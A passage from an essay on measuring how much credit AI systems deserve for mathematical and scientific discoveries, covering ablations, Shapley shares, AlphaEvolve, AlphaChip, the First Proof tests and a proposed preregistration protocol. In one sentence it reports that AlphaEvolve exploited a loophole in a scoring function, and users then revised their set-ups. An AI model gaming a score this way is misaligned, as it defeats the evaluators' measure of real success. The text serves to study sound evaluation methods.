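| Random search | 12 | 1 |

The expert prompt adds 11 successes to random search (from 1 to 12) and 12 to the language model (from 6 to 18). Replacing random search with the language model adds 5 successes with the neutral prompt and 6 with the expert prompt. The measured contribution of each input therefore depends on whether the other is present.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the gains of a group among its members, which is to average what each member adds over every order in which they could join. With two inputs there are two orders:

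- Prompt: (11 + 12) ÷ 2 = 11.5
- Model: (5 + 6) ÷ 2 = 5.5

The shares add up to 17, the gap between the best set-up (18) and the worst (1). The prompt accounts for about two-thirds of the gain. The remaining success comes from the problem statement, the scoring function and luck, rather than from either input.

These shares depend on the baseline. Suppose the evaluator replaces random search with an older language model, which succeeds 15 times with the expert prompt and 4 times with the neutral one. The prompt's share is still 11.5, but the new model's share falls to 2.5 because the older model could already produce many of the successes. Both of the new model's shares are correct. The one based on random search compares it with no intelligence at all, and the one based on the older model compares it with what was available the year before.

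Shares are also less meaningful when the inputs interact strongly. If the model with the expert prompt succeeds 18 times and each of the other three set-ups succeeds once, Shapley's method gives 8.5 successes to each input. But neither input added any successes without the other, so the equal split is a convention, and another rule could divide the 17 extra successes differently and still fit the data.

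Removing inputs one at a time can hide redundant hints. If the prompt and an attached paper both reveal the method, the system may succeed 18 times without the prompt and 18 times without the paper, but only once without both. Removing each alone would make both seem unimportant. The evaluator should therefore start by removing all the suspicious inputs together, and test them separately only if success drops.

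### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, the Google DeepMind system that found the bin-packing rule, also found a large cap set. A cap set here is a collection of eight-digit lists, made up of 0s, 1s and 2s, in which no three lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) reports that FunSearch's cap set contains 512 lists, more than any known before.

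As with bin packing, the language model filled in one missing function. The researchers supplied the rest of the program, called the skeleton, which repeatedly adds the highest-priority list that doesn't break the rule. The function sets the priorities. The researchers found that supplying such a skeleton tends to improve results significantly, although it can restrict what the system can discover.

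We can work out by hand what this skeleton achieves alone. Suppose every list has the same priority and the program breaks ties in counting order. It then accepts every list made only of 0s and 1s. It rejects every list that contains a 2, because changing all the 2s to 0s gives one list it has already accepted, changing them to 1s gives another, and the three lists together break the rule. The result is a cap set of 2⁸, or 256, lists.

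The evolved function doubled the size of the set. It deserves more than half the credit, because a set of 256 was easy to get and the whole improvement on earlier records came from the evolved function. Scores like this are a poor measure of credit because the last few points are often the hardest to gain.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues also report that their results were not very sensitive to the choice of language model, as long as it was trained on enough code. Perhaps the scoring loop was mainly responsible for the results, or perhaps any such model had the necessary skill. Replacing the language model with a program that makes random edits to the code would help distinguish these explanations.

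People contributed more to a related result about how fast cap sets can grow as the lists get longer. FunSearch first raised the best lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read its program, noticed that it treated certain groups of positions alike, and used this symmetry to raise the bound considerably further. An ablation of the later result would have to include a search without the symmetry.

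AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, can rewrite whole files of code. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 problems and compared an expensive language model with one that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. On a fairly easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but still beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it couldn't find the most elaborate constructions. The model's share of the credit can therefore vary a lot between problems, even within the same system.

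Part of AlphaEvolve's performance comes from ordinary computing. In its usual mode, the language model writes a search program, which may then test millions of candidates by itself. To avoid crediting the language model with gains from extra computing time, an evaluator should give the baseline as much time as these search programs get.

AlphaEvolve's users supply a problem description, a starting program and a scoring function. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) adds two later human tasks, interpreting the constructions and proving general theorems from them. It states explicitly that AlphaEvolve did neither in the paper's experiments.

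The description and the scoring function also change as people learn from failed runs. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues studied 11 mathematicians who created more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months, or about 200 each. The mathematicians kept revising their set-ups in response to what the system did, for example when it exploited a loophole in the score. By the last run, the set-up may contain dozens of small lessons that people learned from earlier runs. A useful ablation would compare the results of the first and last versions of the set-up, with any loopholes closed in both.

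Replacing the operator with a newcomer does not remove all expert help here. Bäuerle and colleagues gave the assistant that helps users write their experiments a prompt containing advice from experienced users, such as to ask for a time-limited search program instead of asking directly for an arrangement of points.

### Simple baselines for code evolution

Systems like AlphaEvolve have many parts that decide which programs to keep, combine and show to the language model. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested whether all these parts were necessary. On nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, they compared ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system, with two much simpler methods. One asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other asks for a batch of programs, shows the model three random ones that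 ran successfully, and asks for the next batch.

With a budget of $20 per problem, the independent samples matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the batches did so on six. The batches also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four, probably with less compute and fewer hints.

Both baselines still used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong language model at the time, so the comparison reduces the credit due to the evolutionary machinery but has little bearing on the credit due to the model. The baselines also don't always match AlphaEvolve. On the problem of how many spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve reached 593 and both baselines reached 438. AlphaEvolve may have had a better search, a bigger budget or more expert knowledge, but we can't tell from the published results which of these explain the gap.

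Gideoni and colleagues then varied the prompt for the task of packing 26 circles into a square to maximise the sum of their radii. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt includes the best known result and advice, such as placing larger circles near the centre and considering the corners. The neutral prompt describes only the task and the required code.

| Method | Neutral prompt | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|
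| ShinkaEvolve, runs that reached its published result | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Independent samples, best sum of radii | 2.632 | 2.626 |
| Batches, best sum of radii | 2.636 | 2.621 |

The expert prompt seems to have helped ShinkaEvolve and slightly hurt the baselines. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the prompt's writers watched ShinkaEvolve fail and added advice against its mistakes. If so, the prompt contains the results of earlier runs, and an input inventory should list those runs. An evaluator can't measure a prompt's value on one system and assume it is the same on another.

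The formulation of the problem mattered most in Gideoni and colleagues' study. In one problem, the goal is to find a function that makes a certain quantity as small as possible. AlphaEvolve had lowered the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and both baselines and ShinkaEvolve reached the same value. When the researchers rescaled the function's building blocks and allowed eight instead of four, all three methods reached 0.3482. This human change to the search space lowered the record by roughly 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve's search had.

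The team showed this on only one problem, which they chose. For three others, they showed only the reverse, that every method does worse with a smaller search space, which is less surprising. But they point out that Georgiev and colleagues had observed something similar in AlphaEvolve, where a good formulation or a mention of the right theorem can determine whether the system improves a bound or gets stuck.

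### Google's chip-placement system

In June 2021, Google researchers published a paper in *Nature* on a system, later named AlphaChip, that arranges the parts of a computer chip. It places the large blocks, such as memories, one at a time, and learns by trial and error from a score based on wire length and crowding. A separate routine then places clusters of the chip's many small components. The researchers wrote that the system took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts.

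*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) identified an input that the AlphaChip paper had not mentioned. The code that Google released took as input a position for every component, supplied by a commercial design tool. If the tool had already solved part of the problem, AlphaChip was getting credit for the tool's work.

They tested this with three runs, each starting with all the components stacked at a different point. The final wires were 8–12% longer than in runs that started from the tool's positions. They concluded that the tool's positions helped significantly.

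Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, called this ablation "contrived". They explained that the learning system never sees the initial positions. An earlier step uses those positions to even out the clusters of small components, and stacking everything in one place makes that step produce useless clusters. The test therefore damaged the program as well as removing the information. In their own ablation, on a block of one of Google's chips, they skipped that step and had the clustering program make more even clusters itself.

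Cheng and colleagues later repeated their test with newer code, twice as much training and a version of the chip in a more modern technology. In an updated paper written in 2025, they reported that the positions made little difference.

| Test | Wire length without the tool's positions |
|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, 2023, components stacked | 8–12% longer |
| Goldie and colleagues, balancing step skipped | 0.8% shorter |
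| Cheng and colleagues, updated, components stacked | 3–7% shorter |
| Cheng and colleagues, updated, no positions given | 5% shorter |

The first result was weaker than it looked because each of the stacked tests was a single run. In 18 ordinary runs on the same chip, the wire length had a standard deviation of about 5% of the average, so gaps of 8–12% could be partly due to chance. The change in code, training or chip could also explain why the effect disappeared.

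The suspicion was reasonable, since the input was real and the *Nature* paper did not disclose it. But the later measurements suggest that the input contributed little or nothing. An undisclosed input is a fault in the report whether or not it affected the result, and only a test can show whether it did.

Goldie and colleagues objected that the 2023 study had left out pre-training, in which AlphaChip first practises on other chips, and had used a twentieth as many processes to collect practice data. The updated study included pre-training, using the model Google had released. Pre-training shortened the wires by 22% on BlackParrot, a larger design, so Google was right that leaving it out was unfair to AlphaChip.

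Even so, simulated annealing, a method from 1983, did better. It moves blocks around at random and accepts fewer harmful moves as it goes on. On the same version of BlackParrot, it produced wires 18% shorter than those of the pre-trained AlphaChip. It took 10 hours on 80 processor threads, while AlphaChip took 58 hours on 576 threads and eight graphics processors. AlphaChip won narrowly on at least one other design. Google's strongest evidence is that it uses AlphaChip layouts in its own chips, and that AlphaChip beat two leading commercial tools in a blind internal comparison. Licence terms prevent Google from publishing the details of that comparison, so outsiders can't check the baseline.

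### Discounting built-in knowledge

Ablation results apply to one system on one task. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed a more general measure in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can buy almost any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training, so skill alone reveals little about a system's intelligence. His measure rewards a system for reaching a given skill with less help. In simplified form, a system's score on a task is

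skill × difficulty of generalising ÷ (priors + experience).

Priors are what the system has at the start, and experience is the relevant information it gains in training. Chollet measures priors by how much the starting system reduces the length of the shortest program that solves the task. If that program takes 1,000 bits to write from nothing, but only 100 more bits given the starting system, the starting system already contained 90% of the solution, so its priors are 0.9.

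Suppose two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, each with an experience of 0.1. The first has priors of 0.9, so its divisor is 1. The second has priors of 0.1, so its divisor is 0.2 and it scores five times as high. A program with the answer written into its code would have priors of 1 and would never need to generalise, so it would score zero.

This matches the complaint about AI Feynman's gravity table, where the choice of columns already contained much of the answer. But no program can find the shortest possible program in every case, and nobody knows how much of a given theorem a large language model contains before someone asks for it. Chollet's measure also concerns how efficiently a system learns, so it can't by itself settle who made a particular discovery. It is still useful as a reminder to list a system's built-in knowledge and training alongside the prompt.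 For his own test, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, Chollet listed the basic knowledge that solvers may assume, such as counting and the idea of an object.

### Active information

Another measure, active information, expresses in bits how much help a search receives. If a blind search succeeds with probability p and the assisted search with probability q, the active information is log₂(q/p), so each bit doubles the chance of success.

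William Dembski and Robert Marks developed this measure in the 2000s to support intelligent design, the view that living things show the work of a designer. Biologists overwhelmingly reject that view. Dembski and Marks argued that computer simulations of evolution succeed because their programmers supply information about the target. Some simulations do contain their targets. Richard Dawkins's 1986 "weasel" program, for example, evolves random letters into a line from *Hamlet* by comparing each attempt with that line. Dawkins said so openly, since he only wanted to show how quickly small improvements accumulate. An evaluator can find the formula useful without accepting the conclusion about biology.

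The main weakness of active information is that it depends on the choice of blind search. The *Hamlet* line has 28 characters, counting spaces, and each could be any of 26 letters or a space. A blind search that picks characters at random has a 1 in 27²⁸ chance of success, so a program that always succeeds has about 133 bits of active information. If the blind search instead picks a random line from Shakespeare's works, which have roughly 100,000 lines, the same program has about 17 bits. The formula doesn't determine which comparison is right. An evaluator of AM would face the same choice between a blind search that draws from AM's own concept space and one that draws from all possible Lisp programs.

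The formula also doesn't identify where the help came from. In the invented example, the model with the expert prompt succeeded 18 times as often as random search with the neutral prompt, which is about 4.2 bits, or doublings. Applying Shapley's method to the bits credits 2.6 to the prompt, which a person wrote, and 1.6 to the model, a split of 62% and 38%. Applying it to the number of successes gave 68% and 32%. The split therefore depends on whether one counts successes or bits, even with the same 80 runs and the same baseline.

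### How many runs, and who can pay for them

Chance can easily produce a difference in a small ablation. ShinkaEvolve succeeded in all three runs with the expert prompt but in only one with the neutral prompt. If the prompts had made no difference, all three expert runs would still have been among the four successes 20% of the time.

The table shows roughly how many runs each set-up needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with the usual 5% limit on false alarms.

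| Success with the input | Success without it | Runs in each set-up |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 13 |
| 60% | 30% | 50 |
| 90% | 80% | 220 |
| 60% | 50% | 410 |

Shares can be uncertain even when the main effect is clear. In the invented example, with 20 runs in each set-up, the prompt's share of 11.5 and the model's share of 5.5 each have a margin of error of about 3.4. The evaluator could reasonably say that the prompt mattered more, but not that it should get exactly 68% of the credit.

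Noise can also make a complicated system look better than a simple one. Gideoni and colleagues compared methods that automatically design a series of calls to a language model for solving competition mathematics. Each method tested its designs on 30 questions, three times each, and kept the best. On the next year's questions, the chosen designs lost more than ten percentage points, partly because the search had selected designs that were lucky on the first 30. Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer lost about five points.

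Repeating a run exactly may be impossible. Cheng and colleagues found that AlphaChip could succeed in one run and fail to converge on a solution in another, on the same machine and with the same random seed. An evaluator then has to compare averages over many runs, which costs more. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem in their main comparison because testing all three methods cost over $70 a problem. The 80 runs in the invented example would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at the price of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run.

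A company can use less computation by restarting from a saved point shortly before the decisive step. For example, OpenAI could restart some of its agents at the moment when staff moved them to Navier–Stokes, and include the Euler solution in only half of the prompts. This would measure the value of that one input without repeating the earlier search. It would require the model as it was at that moment, which only OpenAI could have.

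Outsiders usually have to use a different model, which makes the result harder to interpret. If a weaker public model fails with the neutral prompt, the original might still have succeeded. A newer model that succeeds may have had access to the published answer, which would make the expert's hint look unnecessary. The best time for an ablation is therefore before the announcement, while the answer is still private and the original model is available.

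An evaluator who can afford only 40 runs should use them all to test one input, with 20 runs that include it and 20 that don't. The best candidate is an input from someone who already knew something about the answer. Dividing the runs among ten inputs would leave four for each, too few to reliably detect even the largest difference in the table.

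## Running a preregistered discovery trial

In a preregistered trial, the organisers record and date people's choices before anyone sees a result, so evaluators don't have to reconstruct them after an announcement from whatever records survive. Tao (2026) writes in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that much of the public evidence about AI in mathematics suffers from severe reporting bias. People announce successes but not failures, and they often leave out the number of attempts, the human help, the computing used and how much of the answer was already in the literature. A registration can limit the attempts, human help and computing. To keep the system from drawing on an existing answer, the organisers also need problems whose answers nobody has published.

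### What registration changed in medicine and psychology

A heart trial might measure deaths, strokes, blood pressure and twenty other things. In 2000 the United States opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, where researchers declare which measure is the primary outcome, the one readers should use to judge the treatment. Researchers who haven't declared a primary outcome can wait for the data and then choose whichever measure improved.

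*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large drug and supplement trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

| Published | Trials | Registered before publication | Treatment helped on the primary outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 30 | None | 17 (57%) |
| 2000 or later | 25 | All | 2 (8%) |

In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to switch outcomes, they could have reported success in about half of the later trials, not far below the earlier rate.

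Several other things changed around 2000, but Kaplan and Irvin found little support for some rival explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo hardly moved (60% before, 64% after), and 23 of the 25 later trials had industry support, which ought to favour positive results. Two other explanations are harder to dismiss: ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the Institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the decline. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the data can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed at the same time.

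Another difficulty is that 18 of the 25 later trials on their list received their first funding before the registry opened, so many of them probably registered when they were already under way. Registering late can still stop a team from switching outcomes if nobody has seen the results, but it is a weaker safeguard than registering before the first patient enrols. Null results are also common in large trials generally. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome, so 57% is high by comparison and 8% is low.

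Psychologists have a stricter form of preregistration, the registered report. Journal reviewers assess the plan, and the journal then promises to publish the results whatever they are. In 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues found that 44% of registered reports supported the first hypothesis they tested, compared with 96% of ordinary psychology papers, according to *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023).

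Part of that gap may exist because researchers who are guaranteed publication are freer to test unlikely hypotheses, and because careful researchers may be more likely to choose registered reports. Scheel's team also found its ordinary papers by searching for the phrase "test the hypothesis", which may have favoured a particular kind of paper.

Van den Akker and colleagues studied ordinary preregistration, where no journal promises in advance to publish the results. They compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that had no registration, and did not find fewer positive results or smaller effects in the preregistered ones. However, the preregistered studies tended to have larger samples, which detect real effects more often, and this could have hidden a fall in false positives. All the preregistered studies had also been published, and journals prefer positive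 results.

Researchers may also not follow their plans. In *Comparing dream to reality* (2021), Aline Claesen and colleagues compared 27 preregistered studies from the journal *Psychological Science* with their plans. Only two had followed the plan completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed all its deviations and nine disclosed none. The usual changes were to the sample size, the rules for excluding data and the statistical analysis. A deviation can be sensible, but a reader who sees a "preregistered" badge and doesn't open the plan will assume there were none.

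Even careful researchers leave small gaps in their reporting. Van den Akker and colleagues registered a sample of 210 studies and disclosed that they ended with 193, but their text gives reasons for only 15 of the 17 missing studies.

The evidence favours modelling AI trials on the registered report. Filing a plan achieves very little if the AI company then departs from it and publishes only if the result is good. The two features worth copying are a promise to publish every outcome and a person outside the company who compares the report with the plan.

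### First Proof in February 2026

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tested AI systems three times in 2026 and tightened its rules after the first attempt. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released the first batch, ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had answered each with a proof of roughly five pages or less, which they had never posted or presented. They put encrypted answers online and released the readable versions about a week later. The encryption kept the answers from the AI systems, and posting them early kept the organisers from quietly revising an answer after seeing the entries.

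Before choosing the ten questions, they tried about 20 on AI models and left out any for which a model found an existing answer. This test carried a small risk of contamination because, although they had opted out of letting the companies train on their chats, Google would still keep the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30.

Participants ran their own systems, and nobody verified how much people had helped. The organisers set no grading scheme and said the questions should not yet count as a benchmark. Google DeepMind's account of its entry shows how much the organisers left to the participants.

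The FirstProof organisers wanted proofs that used no human mathematical ideas. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked whether a proof still qualifies if the AI repairs an unclear step after a reviewer asks about it. They thought it might, given a full transcript, but noted that only an expert would know which step to ask about. They avoided the issue by pasting in the FirstProof questions unchanged, running the answers through a prewritten checking prompt, and asking the system nothing afterwards.

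The Aletheia team also had to decide whether experts could pick the best of several answers, which the rules didn't seem to forbid. Their score of six correct answers depends on choosing between the answers of two versions of Aletheia, and they admit that they used their own expertise to choose. Choosing by coin toss would have given 4.5 correct answers on average. They add that their study doesn't represent all of Google's work on First Proof, so the company's total number of attempts is unknown.

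Feng and colleagues also had to define "correct", which they took to mean publishable after minor revisions. They found the experts themselves, and some of the experts had ties to Google. On Problem 8, five of the seven experts accepted the proof. None of the seven thought it contained an error, but they disagreed about whether its missing details were minor.

Finally, they had to show that they finished before the official answers appeared. They couldn't get permission to publish in time, so they emailed their solutions to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline. They included one wrong file, so the email doesn't show when one version answered Problem 10. The email did contain the other version's correct answer, so the score was unaffected.

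Feng and colleagues disclosed all these decisions. But OpenAI's team made different ones, including letting people prompt the model during the run, so its five accepted solutions aren't directly comparable to Aletheia's six.

### The second batch, run by the organisers

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the systems themselves. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, for which OpenAI supplied only a prompt, and three harnesses from universities. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt at each of the ten problems, with no human input. The organisers then published the logs, the harness code, the answers and the referees' reports.

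| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | Participants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Judges | Informal discussion | About 30 blind referees | About 30 blind referees |
| Penalty for wrong answers | No | No | Yes |
| Best single system | 6 of 10, by its developers' count | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

These rules limited participation. The organisers accepted only models that anyone could use, which excluded the companies' strongest internal systems. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that only OpenAI and the three academic groups agreed to take part.

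The referees met at Harvard for two days. They saw each answer under an animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, and at least two referees graded each answer. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. When referees weren't sure whether a mathematical gap was minor, the organisers told them to ask whether they would trust a specialist to fix it without checking the repair. This rule is much easier to apply than "publishable", and Feng and colleagues could have used something like it for Problem 8. Howlett still calls the threshold somewhat murky.

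Seven problems were each solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that uses several companies' models, solved six for about $3,200. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five for $117.

The organisers also asked the problem contributors to register a statement before the test describing the proof strategy, what was new in it and how hard the problem was. This made the referees' comments on novelty more reliable, because the contributors couldn't decide afterwards that an AI's idea had been obvious.

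Problem 5, about an equation with random noise, shows the benefit. Its contributors had registered that the equation was too irregular for several classical methods and that their own proof had taken four to five weeks. ProofCouncil made a classical route work and proved a stronger intermediate result than theirs. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless, and the editors called it novel.

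Problem 2, by contrast, was a variant of an old question that Richard Schwartz had recently settled, about how short a paper Möbius band can be for its width. Schwartz contributed the problem and worded it so that a system couldn't simply quote his theorem. He registered a prediction that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve it fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. He also registered that he would be "wildly impressed" if an AI found a correct proof unlike his own.

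Three systems solved it, all by adapting his earlier proof. Two reused even his labels B, T, D and H without citing his paper, and ProofCouncil's answer followed parts of it line by line. The third cited the paper only as background to a different part of the argument. When one answer cited two older papers on the subject, a referee whose identity the organisers say readers can deduce wrote, "it is pretty shocking that mine is not."

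All three answers passed because the organisers had told referees not to mark a correct proof below "minor revisions" for poor citation. A reader who sees only the score would count Problem 2 and Problem 5 equally, though they are almost opposites as evidence of who found what. The systems did useful work in translating Schwartz's argument to a new setting, but he supplied the central idea and had said beforehand where to look for it.

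The organisers also disclosed that ProofCouncil produced nothing on Problem 6 because OpenAI's service kept returning errors until the harness ran out of time. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to the same problem came from a separate retry, and it passed. Abouzaid and colleagues think ProofCouncil would probably have solved the problem too. A retry rule written in advance would have made this guess unnecessary.

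### The third batch and the penalty for wrong answers

Five systems took part in October, including GPT-6 Astra and a harness from Anthropic. First Proof (2026) announced in a press release that ProofCouncil, now using newer models, solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36.

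The press release describes the nine solved problems as two more than ProofCouncil solved in June, which implies a June total of seven. But the referees had passed only six of its answers then, so the total apparently includes an answer to Problem 6, which ProofCouncil never produced. The batches are also hard to compare exactly because the problems were different and the limit on proofs was longer.

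In First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), a wrong answer lowered a system's score. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses a point. A system that is 30% sure of its proof would lose 0.4 points on average by submitting it, so it should leave the problem unanswered. Without a penalty, it should always submit, and the referees would then have to find the good proofs among the bad ones, which is a form of human filtering. A chart in the paper shows that Anthropic's harness left some problems unanswered.

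The referees also scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so that a single grade wouldn't hide a case like Schwartz's. They judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's.

### What First Proof leaves out

In all three batches, people chose the problems and stated them precisely. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues say that their test covers only the last and best-specified stage of research, after someone has found the right question and the concepts for answering it. By the second batch, the organisers still had no concrete proposal for testing whether an AI can come up with an interesting conjecture or a useful definition.

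The wording of a problem can also give away part of the answer. Problem 2 told the systems to prove that the limiting value was √3. Problems 1 and 8 asked whether something was true, and Princeton's harness tried to prove the wrong answer on both. Anyone who reads the organisers' rules also learns that each problem has a solution of at most a certain length, which a mathematician working on an open problem wouldn't know.

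The organisers' pre-tests also made the second batch of problems harder. Contributors first gave their problems to several leading models for 30 minutes each, and none of the models solved any of the ten that were used. The score of seven out of ten may therefore underestimate how often the systems that achieved it would succeed on an average lemma, and it can't be used to predict their success on a famous conjecture.

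### A protocol for a discovery trial

First Proof tests whether a system can reproduce results that people already have. A trial of discovery needs problems that nobody has solved, but most of the procedure carries over. The organisers should settle these points in order:

1. Freeze the system. Record the exact model version, the harness code, every prompt and the representation of the problem. Someone who doesn't know of a promising answer should write the prompts and choose the representation, since a hint is still a hint after it has been frozen.
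2. Name the pool of problems and the way of sampling from it. A random draw from a published list prevents the team from picking the cases it expects to win.
3. Fix the attempt budget and the stopping rule. Otherwise the team can carry on until something works. The rule should also cover crashes and retries.
4. Log every intervention, with the time and the person's name. The log should include occasions when someone read the output and decided to leave the system alone, because that is also a choice.
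5. Seal the criteria for success and novelty. The organisers can publish a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters so much as a comma. Nobody can recover the text from the code, but anyone can check the text against it later.
6. Appoint blind judges. They should not know which candidates came from the system, and some of the candidates should come from elsewhere.
7. Report all outcomes and all deviations, including runs that crashed and results that embarrass somebody. A person outside the team should compare the report with the plan line by line.

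The plan should also include any re-encoding tests and ablations, because a team that adds them after a success can choose versions it expects the system to pass.

### An invented laboratory trial

Suppose a company says its AI system can discover corrosion inhibitors (substances that slow the rusting or dissolving of metal) without guidance from chemists. The company and a university laboratory register the following plan.

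| Step | Registered plan |
|---|---|
| Freeze | One model version and one harness. A chemist from another field writes a one-page prompt. The system sees each compound only as a structural formula. |
| Pool | 40 pairs of a metal and a liquid, such as copper in vinegar. A public lottery draw on the following day decides which eight the system gets. |
| Budget | One run of 48 hours per pair. The system must name ten compounds from a supplier's catalogue of 20,000. One restart after a crash. Compounds out of stock count as failures. |
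| Interventions | None allowed except restarts. Software records every login. |
| Success | The compound at least halves the loss of metal over 14 days, and does so again with fresh metal and a fresh bottle. |
| Novelty | No earlier report of the compound as an inhibitor. Two corrosion specialists also seal a list of the chemical families they would have tried first. |
| Judges | Technicians test coded vials, half of them holding compounds drawn at random from the catalogue. The people who search the literature don't know the source either. |
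| Pass mark | At least five confirmed and unreported inhibitors, and at least three times as many confirmed inhibitors as the random draw. |

The "Success" row requires a second test because measurements vary. If a useless compound has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, about four of 80 useless compounds will pass the first test, but on average only 0.2 will pass both.

After three months the laboratory opens the codes and reports these results:

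| Stage | System's 80 compounds | 80 random compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the first test | 14 | 4 |
| Passed again on fresh material | 9 | 1 |
| Also unreported | 6 | 1 |
| Also outside the specialists' families | 2 | 1 |

The system meets both parts of the pass mark. If it were no better than a random draw, the ten confirmed inhibitors would split nine to one or more unevenly only about 2% of the time. The evidence is a little weaker than that because the system may have named several similar compounds for the same metal, and these would tend to succeed or fail together.

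The last row changes what the company can claim. Four of the six unreported inhibitors belong to families that specialists would have tried anyway. Among the surprising ones, the system leads the random draw by two to one, which could easily be luck. An accurate announcement would say that the system is good at finding familiar kinds of inhibitors, some of them unreported, and that the trial couldn't show whether it finds unexpected ones. Without the sealed list, the company's chemists might have looked at the six compounds and sincerely believed that nobody would have thought of them.

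The laboratory also reports its deviations. Three of the system's compounds were out of stock and counted as failures, as planned. One run crashed and restarted, which the plan allowed. The plan didn't cover broken equipment, and a humidity control failed while the laboratory was testing compounds for one of the eight pairs. The laboratory therefore gives the confirmed totals with that pair (nine to one) and without it (eight to one), so readers can see that the equipment failure didn't matter.

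People still chose corrosion as the subject, drew up the 40 pairs, and limited the search to things a supplier sells. The registration lists these inputs with dates, so nobody has to reconstruct them from interviews.

### Can anyone plan a discovery?

The obvious objection to preregistration is that a discovery is something nobody expected. Jocelyn Bell Burnell couldn't have registered the hypothesis that her telescope would detect pulsars, because nobody knew they existed. A rule that counted only planned findings would have excluded her discovery, and would push AI developers towards questions with predictable answers.

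A discovery trial can register the procedure and leave the finding open. Bell Burnell's team could have registered which part of the sky the telescope would scan, for how many months, and who would read the charts. When the odd signal appeared, they could have registered a prediction about it, such as that it would return whenever the same patch of sky passed overhead, and then checked new charts. The first stage can be entirely exploratory, but the second needs new data because the prediction came from the old data, which therefore can't be used to test it.

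Registered reports already work in roughly this way. Researchers may add analyses they thought of later if they label them, and nearly all published reports contain some. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers reviewed 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics in psychology and neuroscience. They rated the two kinds about equally for novelty and creativity, and rated the registered reports higher for rigour. These ratings give no sign that planning reduces originality, but the sample is small and scientists with wild ideas may avoid the format, so the question remains open.

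The same division suits systems such as AlphaEvolve, whose users revise their set-ups many times as they work. Users can explore freely, then freeze the final version and run it on problems that played no part in the revisions.

The reply works less well for a single major theorem. Nobody can rediscover OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in a new trial, and a later trial on other problems would test the system's general ability without showing where the decisive idea came from in September 2026. For results like this, the registration has to come before the search. On the morning of 1 September, OpenAI could have published the fingerprint of a file containing its list of problems, its first prompts and its reasons for starting. This would have taken minutes and revealed nothing to competitors. If the company had also published a new fingerprint each time staff changed the prompts, it could later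 have proved what it had told the agents before and after Buckmaster's email of 3 September.
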